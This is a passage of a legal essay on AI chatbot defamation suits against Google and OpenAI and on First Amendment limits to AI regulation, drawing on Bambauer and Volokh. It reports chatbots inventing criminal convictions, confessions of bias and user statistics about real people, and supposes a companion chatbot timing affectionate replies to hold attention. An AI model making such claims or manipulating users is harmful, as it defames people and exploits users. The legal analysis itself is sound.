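Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Starbuck had not properly alleged damages, publication to other people or actual malice. It did not rely on Section 230, and it assumed for purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory. Adams denied the motion on July 24, 2026, so the case can proceed to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence.

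The ruling is a weaker precedent than it may appear because Delaware lets a suit past this stage if success is merely conceivable, a standard Adams relied on heavily. Starbuck alleged, for instance, that Google's AI had admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him and to spreading falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that a chatbot that invents criminal convictions can also invent confessions and statistics. Adams called the bias theory "sensational" but declined to reject it before anyone had examined how the system worked.

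Google also relied on *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case in which ChatGPT, asked to analyze a legal complaint, made up embezzlement allegations against Walters. OpenAI won in May 2025. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* explains that, in the court's view, a reasonable person in the user's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because the user knew ChatGPT sometimes makes things up. The court also found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false. Adams distinguished the case because the Georgia court had ruled after discovery, and because Starbuck says he told Google about the problem.

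A similar dispute is pending in federal court in Illinois, where plaintiffs must plead a plausible claim, not just a conceivable one. James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, says Google's AI Overviews falsely reported that he was serving a life sentence. In September 2026, the judge let part of his suit proceed. According to the blog post *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, Keene has since alleged that the false statements continued into late September, long after he complained.

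### From a complaint to liability

Starbuck's main theory is that Google acts with actual malice if its chatbot repeats a false claim after he has complained about it. Once he tells Google that the chatbot is inventing a conviction, the people responsible for the chatbot know the claim is false. They could retrain the model or filter its answers, but they don't, so when the chatbot repeats the claim to another user, Google has published something its staff knew was untrue. Jotwell notes that Volokh, in his article on AI libel, calls his version of this rule "notice-and-blocking".

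The complaint to the company has to identify the false statement, because it isn't enough for the company to know that chatbots make mistakes. That could be a problem for Starbuck. Adams had not seen his letters and held only that they might have listed the same 22 statements. But the last statement, an October claim that Starbuck had shot a man in the leg, came two months after the second letter. Unless Google's AI had made the claim before, no one could have warned the company about it.

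A plaintiff suing an organisation must show that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice, and Google argued that a letter to its lawyers did not show this. Adams thought the legal department might be among those responsible, because so many people help run such a system.

The theory also assumes that Google could have stopped the statements. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have done so, but Adams replied in a footnote that no binding precedent required Starbuck to explain this at this stage.

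That footnote postpones the question that worries Bambauer most. In the May 2025 episode with Volokh, she agreed that he was "absolutely right" about the wording of Section 230 but saw a policy problem in the result. A company might receive many accurate complaints and still have no reliable way to reduce its chatbot's errors to an acceptable level. If so, its failure to stop the errors is weak evidence that it was reckless.

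She also asked what would happen if a chatbot said something accurate but humiliating about her and she complained. The company would have to investigate or delete the statement. Deleting it is cheaper, because the person it embarrasses may threaten to sue, while users who never see it are unlikely to. Bambauer noted that fear of such automatic deletion is one reason courts have read Section 230 broadly. In the earlier episode, she had warned that people could exploit a complaint system to make their own records look better than they are.

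The actual malice standard provides some protection, since a true statement is not defamatory and a bare denial does not prove that a company knew a statement was false. But a company that wants to avoid a lawsuit may block the answer anyway. Courts could make this less likely by giving the most weight to complaints that are easy to verify. Google could much more easily check whether a court record cited by its chatbot exists than decide which of two former business partners is lying.

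Bambauer worried that machines might produce falsehoods more often than people do. Volokh replied that a chatbot usually gives a false answer to one person at a time, while a newspaper reaches hundreds of thousands at once. Bambauer agreed, but said she was probably more worried than he was about the effects of liability. Her remaining objection is that there are so few companies. With so much information passing through a single "choke point", she said, lawmakers might be unable to resist demanding an unreasonable level of accuracy.

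Volokh recognises many of these drawbacks. He expects that negligence suits would push companies to limit what their programs say about real people, and that legal bills would hurt start-ups more than OpenAI. He still doubts that Congress should rule out liability. He sees *New York Times v. Sullivan* as a compromise, because three of the nine justices wanted to protect even some deliberate falsehoods and the majority refused. Also, under Section 230, someone defamed in a Facebook post can still sue whoever wrote it, but if AI companies were immune, there would be no other author to sue.

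The two returned to the subject in a July 2026 episode (Volokh and Bambauer (2026)), after Adams's decision. The episode's summary treats Section 230 as no defence for AI-generated content and raises the possibility of "a wave of costly litigation". It does not separate the two speakers' views, so it does not show whether Bambauer's view of the policy has changed.

### What a better design would have to do

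If courts start to apply something like product liability to AI models, Bambauer wants them to keep the limits they have developed for other products. Plaintiffs usually prove a design defect by pointing to a safer, workable alternative design. She would require plaintiffs suing over AI models to show that the alternative reduces the harm in question without making other problems worse.

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells some users that Daniel Reyes, a dentist, went to prison for insurance fraud, and the company responds by blocking every answer that contains his name. Of the 1,000 answers a month that would have mentioned a Daniel Reyes, 20 would have included the false claim, so the filter also blocks 980 that would not. Patients can't get the clinic's opening hours from the chatbot, and voters can't get information about a city councillor who is also called Daniel Reyes. If the state later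 suspends the dentist's licence, the chatbot won't mention that either. The filter fails Bambauer's test even though it stops every instance of the libel.

A more promising design would have the program look for a published source before it says that a named person committed a crime. That would stop most of the 20 false answers and leave nearly all of the others unchanged, though it would sometimes omit a real conviction that the search had missed. Bambauer's condition, taken literally, would rule out even this design. She probably meant that courts should weigh the loss of accurate answers against the reduction in false ones, since almost any safety feature has some drawback.

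The judge in *Garcia* avoided this problem by allowing product claims over the app's features but not over its ideas or expressions. A libel plaintiff can't easily separate features from expression, because the words themselves cause the injury.

Nina Brown argued for a product liability approach in the same 2023 symposium as Bambauer's essay on negligence. According to Kaminski's Jotwell review of both, Brown thinks AI developers will almost never have the intent that defamation law requires. Brown would therefore ask whether a developer designed its model in a way that made defamatory statements likely. Her examples include training on data full of falsehoods, favouring sensational content over accuracy, and failing to test the system or take steps against hallucinations (false statements that a model invents).

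Brown's approach would help people who were defamed before they had any chance to complain. But proving that a company skipped its tests does not prove that a better model was possible, which Bambauer would require plaintiffs to show. Kaminski hopes that Brown's approach could also survive the Supreme Court's First Amendment reasoning in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), but is not sure that it would. The Court required proof of the speaker's mental state before the state could punish threats, because people who fear crossing an unclear line may avoid lawful speech too. This constitutional problem is greatest for public figures like Starbuck, who would be using a design claim to avoid proving actual malice.

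### Users who pass it on

Bambauer disagreed with Volokh that immunity for AI companies would leave the victim with nobody to sue. Starbuck had learned about Meta's chatbot because someone posted its output as if it were true. She suggested that people who irresponsibly repost such claims could be liable, which would make up for at least part of what victims would lose through the immunity.

Volokh replied that the person who posted the statement about Starbuck probably believed it. Starbuck is likely a public figure, so that sincere belief, however foolish, would defeat a defamation claim against the poster. Much of the damage is also hidden from the person harmed. An employer who asks a chatbot about an applicant may not call back, and the applicant will never find out why.

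Bambauer's suggestion would work better for private figures, who generally need to prove only negligence. But Section 230 could still block their claims, because it protects users as well as companies. Volokh and Bambauer noted in April 2026 that many courts have applied it to people who retweet a libel. If Meta's program is the source of a false statement, as Volokh argues, Meta could be liable, but a user who copies the statement unchanged could claim Section 230's protection for passing on information from someone else.

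*Inevitable Errors* (Lidsky and Daves, 2025) proposes more protection for AI companies, combined with liability for careless users. Lyrissa Lidsky and Andrew Daves argue that hallucinations are inevitable and sometimes even desirable, so the law should leave "breathing space" for them, as it does for some human mistakes. In return, companies would have to warn users how common hallucinations are and keep search records for a limited time. Users who negligently spread false output would be in the same position as a journalist who relies on a bad source. Lidsky, a colleague of Bambauer's at the University of Florida, is also helping to write an influential new summary of American defamation law, and she discussed AI libel with both hosts of *Free Speech Unmuted* in a December 2025 episode (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025).

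The search records would help with the harm that Volokh described, since a plaintiff could find out whether anyone else had received the false answer. Starbuck currently relies on two people he has not named, some unspecified contacts and the chatbot's own figure of 2.8 million users. The warnings are more contentious because they would help companies argue, as OpenAI did in *Walters*, that reasonable readers don't take chatbot output as fact. Volokh has argued that a statement can be defamatory even when readers know there is a considerable risk of error.

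A company that met both duties would count as a distributor, like a bookshop. Distributors are generally not liable for a libel unless they know or have reason to know about it. This would protect OpenAI from a suit over an error that nobody had reported, but once someone complained, the company would again have to decide whether to investigate or just block the answer.

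## Government rules on AI content, safety and disclosure

Libel and negligence suits begin after an injury, but legislatures and agencies can act earlier by telling AI companies what their chatbots may say, who may use them and what the companies must disclose. Bambauer has said little in public about such rules. Free Speech Unmuted listed no episode on an AI bill between January and July 2025, and its only listed AI episode from April to October 2026 was on Starbuck's suit against Google. She has said that a state could not forbid chatbots to criticise its governor, but her views on most other AI rules must be inferred from her work on data, advertising and social media.

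### Her work on earlier information rules

In *Is Data Speech?*, a 2014 article in the Stanford Law Review, Bambauer rejected the assumption behind many privacy laws that collecting data is not speech. She argued that when it is unclear whether the First Amendment covers a rule, courts should examine the government's motive, and that a rule meant to interfere with the creation of knowledge should face First Amendment scrutiny. At an early presentation, Bambauer counted any intentionally recorded information as data, from handwritten notes to server records, according to notes taken by the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2013, *Santa Clara Internet Law WIP part 4*).

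One objection is that governments regulate the flow of information all the time. Tushnet (2013), in *Free Expression Scholars Conference part 3*, lists securities, sexual harassment and antitrust law as examples raised at a later workshop. The notes also include a partial answer, that harassment law is about using information to make decisions about someone's job and antitrust law is about collusion. This answer doesn't work for securities law, which requires companies to publish certain information.

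*Snake Oil Speech* (Bambauer, 2018) is about false and unproven claims. Bambauer divides factual claims into accepted knowledge, "anti-knowledge" that contradicts it, and contested knowledge, for which the evidence is thin or mixed. In the 1970s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stopped the egg industry from advertising that no reliable evidence linked eggs to heart attacks. Most later research supported the industry. Bambauer faults the FTC for not asking what people would eat if they gave up eggs, since the answer might have been beef or pork.

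She would have regulators consider the risk of a claim as well as the chance that it is false. Her formula is:

risk = (loss if false × probability false) − (benefit if true × probability true)

Suppose an advertisement says that a herbal tea relieves migraines, and the claim has a 60% chance of being false. If buyers would lose 5 units of welfare from a false claim and gain 20 from a true one, the risk is (0.6 × 5) − (0.4 × 20) = −5, and the regulator should leave the advertisement alone. If the product is instead a drug with serious side effects, and the loss from a false claim is 50, the risk is (0.6 × 50) − (0.4 × 20) = 22. That could justify a restriction even though the evidence is no weaker.

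Bambauer would use this calculation only for commercial claims, because she doubts that governments can judge public debate dispassionately. In public debate, she would fully protect contested claims, but she would let the state act against anti-knowledge that is likely to cause serious harm if the speaker has a culpable state of mind. She wrote that no modern case makes the caution in *Winter*, the mushroom encyclopedia case, a constitutional requirement. She assumed that the speaker would need to have something like actual malice, which is harder for plaintiffs to prove than the negligence she has since considered as a basis for chatbot liability. The standards may differ because other people can answer a false claim made in public more easily than one made in a private chat.

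Bambauer was more hostile to the platform bills she examined in *The Misbegotten War Against Curation* (2023). Social media companies compete largely through how they select and rank posts, so rules about ranking regulate the product itself. She thought Texas's ban on viewpoint discrimination by platforms would draw courts into deciding what counts as a viewpoint, and that compliance costs would protect large companies from new rivals. She wrote this even though she believed platforms had treated conservatives unfairly.

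*The Demand for Bullshit and Its Improbable Legal Solutions*, a 2026 article by Bambauer and Lila Greenberg, gives another reason to doubt such rules. People often choose news that confirms their beliefs and helps them belong, and outlets must supply it to survive. Rules that target outlets therefore miss much of the problem. The article suggests treating media as a widely shared vice, making truth-seeking more rewarding, and encouraging critical thinking.

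### Rules about what chatbots may say

Under Bambauer's purpose test, the First Amendment plainly covers a ban on chatbot criticism of a governor, and no legitimate interest could justify one. A federal court reached a similar result in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case about a California law on election deepfakes. According to FIRE, the court held that the law's restrictions and disclosure requirements both violated the First Amendment, and that the protection of satire and political criticism extends to content people make with new technology.

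According to FIRE, New York's S 5668 would require every chatbot user to verify their age and would fine providers when a "misleading" or "harmful" reply causes demonstrable harm. Bambauer would probably object to the fines, since "misleading" could include contested claims about diet or medicine that later turn out to be right. But *Snake Oil Speech* suggests that she might accept a narrower rule, such as fining a company that knowingly let its chatbot call death cap mushrooms edible, because that claim contradicts accepted knowledge and can kill people.

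Some lawmakers worry more about manipulation than falsehood. In the early podcast episode on AI, Volokh and Bambauer discussed whether AI might become too good at stirring people's emotions. Bambauer was mostly sceptical, because good writing has always been somewhat manipulative. But she thought that governments may regulate recreational drugs partly because the drugs take over the mind, and that an AI system with a comparably strong effect would raise an interesting question. "I'm not sure we're there yet," she said.

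A ban on flattery would also conflict with her argument about demand. If users prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, a company that makes its chatbot less agreeable may lose them to a competitor. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel, Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a technology trade group, argued that how strongly a chatbot disagrees with its users is an expressive choice by its developer. Bambauer wouldn't need that argument, because her test depends on what the government is trying to change.

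### Age checks for companion chatbots

The best-known federal proposal is the GUARD Act, introduced in the Senate in October 2025. The original bill would bar minors from "AI companions" (chatbots that simulate friendship or other emotional relationships) and require companies to verify users' ages. The Senate Judiciary Committee has approved the bill, according to *Overzealous AI regulation is a danger to free speech*, an opinion column in The Blaze that opposes it. It then needed to pass the full Senate and the House. NetChoice objected that a separate Senate proposal, the CHATBOT Act, would make families prove parent-child relationships with documents.

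The most relevant precedent is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which the Supreme Court decided 6–3 in June 2025. The Court upheld a Texas law that requires websites to check users' ages if at least a third of their content is pornographic. Adults have a right to see most pornography, but minors do not, and the majority reasoned that a state may check ages to keep minors from seeing it. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the government to satisfy than strict scrutiny.

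Bambauer had predicted that the Court would strike the law down. On a Hoover Institution (2025) podcast recorded four days after the ruling, she said the decision made her "nervous". She saw the beginnings of a doctrine that would let states burden every adult user to protect minors, and wondered if it might spread to social media. Age checks take adults' time, reduce their privacy and would keep some of them away from lawful material. She thought filters on children's devices might work better, partly because foreign sites could ignore Texas law.

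Volokh read the ruling more narrowly, as supporting age checks only where the law may keep minors from the speech. In *Brown*, the Court held that minors have a right to buy violent video games, so a state could not rely on *Paxton* to justify checking every buyer's age. Bambauer said this was "probably right".

They did not discuss companion chatbots, but the reasoning suggests that the First Amendment would apply to the GUARD Act under her test, because the Act tries to protect children from the effects of conversations. A state could then make a good case for checking ages before a chatbot engages in explicit sexual role play, which resembles the material in *Paxton*. It would be much harder to defend an age check for a companion that helps a lonely 15-year-old practise Spanish, because a court would first have to accept that the state may keep teenagers away from such conversations.

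Bambauer approved of the age-check claim in *Garcia*, so she doesn't oppose all age checks. But a law requiring checks for every companion chatbot affects many more adults than a single verdict does. Privacy may also be a bigger problem than it was in *Paxton*. Bambauer agreed with Justice Clarence Thomas that pornography sites and their visitors share an interest in secrecy. A companion app, by contrast, might keep months of intimate conversations because its service depends on remembering the user, and an identity check could attach a legal name to them.

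Supporters of age checks see less of a First Amendment problem. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* that a chatbot is an interactive service for individual users, not a "modern public square" like social media. On that view, legislatures have more room to require accounts, age checks and parental oversight. But the First Amendment also protects private reading, which weakens this distinction. In *Lamont*, the addressees' rights did not depend on a public forum.

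### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

A rule can also require companies to say something. The leading case on compelled disclosure is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this, because a state may make advertisers include purely factual and uncontroversial information about their own services. The requirement must reasonably relate to an interest such as preventing deception, and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

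The Court limited this lenient approach in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to post a notice about free and low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed centres to state that they were unlicensed, in large type and in as many as 13 languages. Although this notice was a fact about the centres themselves, the Court rejected the rule because the state had not justified such a heavy burden.

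Many proposals would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a companion chatbot could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human. Users known to be minors must also get reminders at least every three hours. The bill's sponsor raised possible constitutional problems while it was in committee, according to Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025). As introduced, the GUARD Act would require a notice at the start of every conversation and then every 30 minutes.

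Bambauer does not appear to have taken a position on these notices, but her work suggests she would accept a simple one, because it adds a true fact to what the user knows and helps prevent deception. *Snake Oil Speech* includes compelled disclosure among its alternatives to restricting advertisements. Even a participant in *AI and the First Amendment*, a discussion published by the technology investor Andreessen Horowitz, thought companies would have a weak First Amendment case against factual warnings that plainly come from the government.

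FIRE objects that blanket notices cover many ordinary interactions in which nobody needs a warning. A person using a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet may find a reminder every half hour useless, and a reminder during an interactive story would interrupt it. SB 243's initial notice is easier to defend because it applies only when someone might be misled.

It is legally riskier for a state to require warnings about harm than a notice that the user is talking to software. The Texas law in *Paxton* originally also required pornography sites to post health warnings. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit let the law's age checks take effect but kept the warnings blocked, according to Ballotpedia's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*. A required notice that companion chatbots cause depression would face the same difficulty unless the evidence were strong. Labels on AI-generated pictures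 raise a different problem because they attach a message to something a user may have made as art or satire. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* criticises Washington's HB 1170 for requiring hidden markers in AI-generated images, video and audio without identifying a specific harm.

### Reporting safety tests

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

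The main constitutional threat to such laws is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a Ninth Circuit decision on a California law requiring social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that the reports probably compelled companies to express views on contentious political questions. Because the reports were not commercial speech, the court applied strict scrutiny and concluded that the requirement would probably fail.

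A requirement to report that a model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks seems easier to defend, because the result is a fact about the company's own product and publishing it doesn't commit the company to a political opinion. A demand to explain how the company balances free expression against social harm would be much closer to *X Corp.* SB 53 has elements of both, since developers must describe their assessments and their own thresholds for unacceptable risk.

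Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Lawfare reports that a district judge refused on March 4, 2026 to block the law, and that it stayed in effect while xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit may therefore soon say more about AI disclosure. According to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), 28 scholars and civil society organisations joined a brief supporting the law.

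Bambauer's earlier works suggest different views of safety reporting. *Snake Oil Speech* proposed that companies publish the evidence for and against their advertising claims and report adverse events, and that those whose products pass high-quality tests receive some protection from liability. A duty to report test results fits that approach well. But in *The Misbegotten War Against Curation*, she described transparency and self-assessment requirements for platforms as basically an admission that policymakers had no theory of what makes an algorithm good or bad. She did think disclosure could help users choose between platforms, and that the FTC could punish a company for breaking a specific promise.

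These positions are compatible if the state can specify the danger it wants to measure. This suggests Bambauer would be more comfortable with requiring reports on whether a model can sabotage a power grid than with requiring an essay on its effects on democracy. Sylvain (2026), in *Transparency as a Regulatory Duty*, gives a reason to value even the vaguer assessments, comparing them to environmental impact statements that push organisations to consider harms they might otherwise ignore. But that benefit could make the reporting duty harder to defend against a First Amendment challenge. If the real aim is to push a company to change what its chatbot says about politics, the duty would count as an indirect content rule under Bambauer's test.

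### Licensing and safety standards

Regulators have more freedom to set rules when they treat an AI system as a product. In EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, consumer and privacy groups compare chatbots to phone chargers that start fires and airbags that fail to deploy. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) say they drafted this model legislation to survive constitutional challenges. At the September panel, EPIC's Megan Iorio did not deny that AI raises free speech issues. She said governments' wish to control what people learn is probably the largest danger, but that many of the things developers do to build a chatbot are not expressive.

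The difficulty is deciding which features those are. In the Hoover Institution's *Does First Amendment Protect Supposedly Addictive Algorithms*, the Emory law professor Matthew Lawrence described rewards that arrive at unpredictable intervals, which slot machines use to keep people playing. He said there was an argument that the First Amendment does not apply to a rule against this, since users never see how the timing works. Bambauer agreed that states can regulate gambling, but said this is because it involves a money transaction. She pointed out that news outlets and politicians also experiment with messages that keep people coming back. A companion chatbot that delays its affectionate replies to hold a user's attention is somewhere between gambling and these messages.

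Licensing is the most ambitious kind of safety rule. Courts distrust licences for speech because officials can use vague standards or delays against speakers they dislike. A licence for powerful AI models would be easier to defend if it depended on published technical tests, with firm deadlines and quick appeals. The Supreme Court has allowed severe restrictions on communications technology for reasons other than content. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), it assumed that the First Amendment applied but still upheld a law banning the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court's main reason was the data the app collects.

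Under Bambauer's test, part of such a licensing scheme would fall outside the First Amendment. If a model can break into a hospital's network on its own, it can harm patients without anyone reading or believing anything, and the state can require tests and safeguards as it would for other dangerous machinery. The First Amendment would apply if the danger is that the model will teach someone to make a pathogen, because that harm depends on what the person learns. The government would then probably face strict scrutiny. Volokh noted in the *Paxton* episode that the majority counted only one content-based restriction the Court had upheld under that standard, a ban on giving foreign terrorist organisations certain kinds of support, including training and expert advice.
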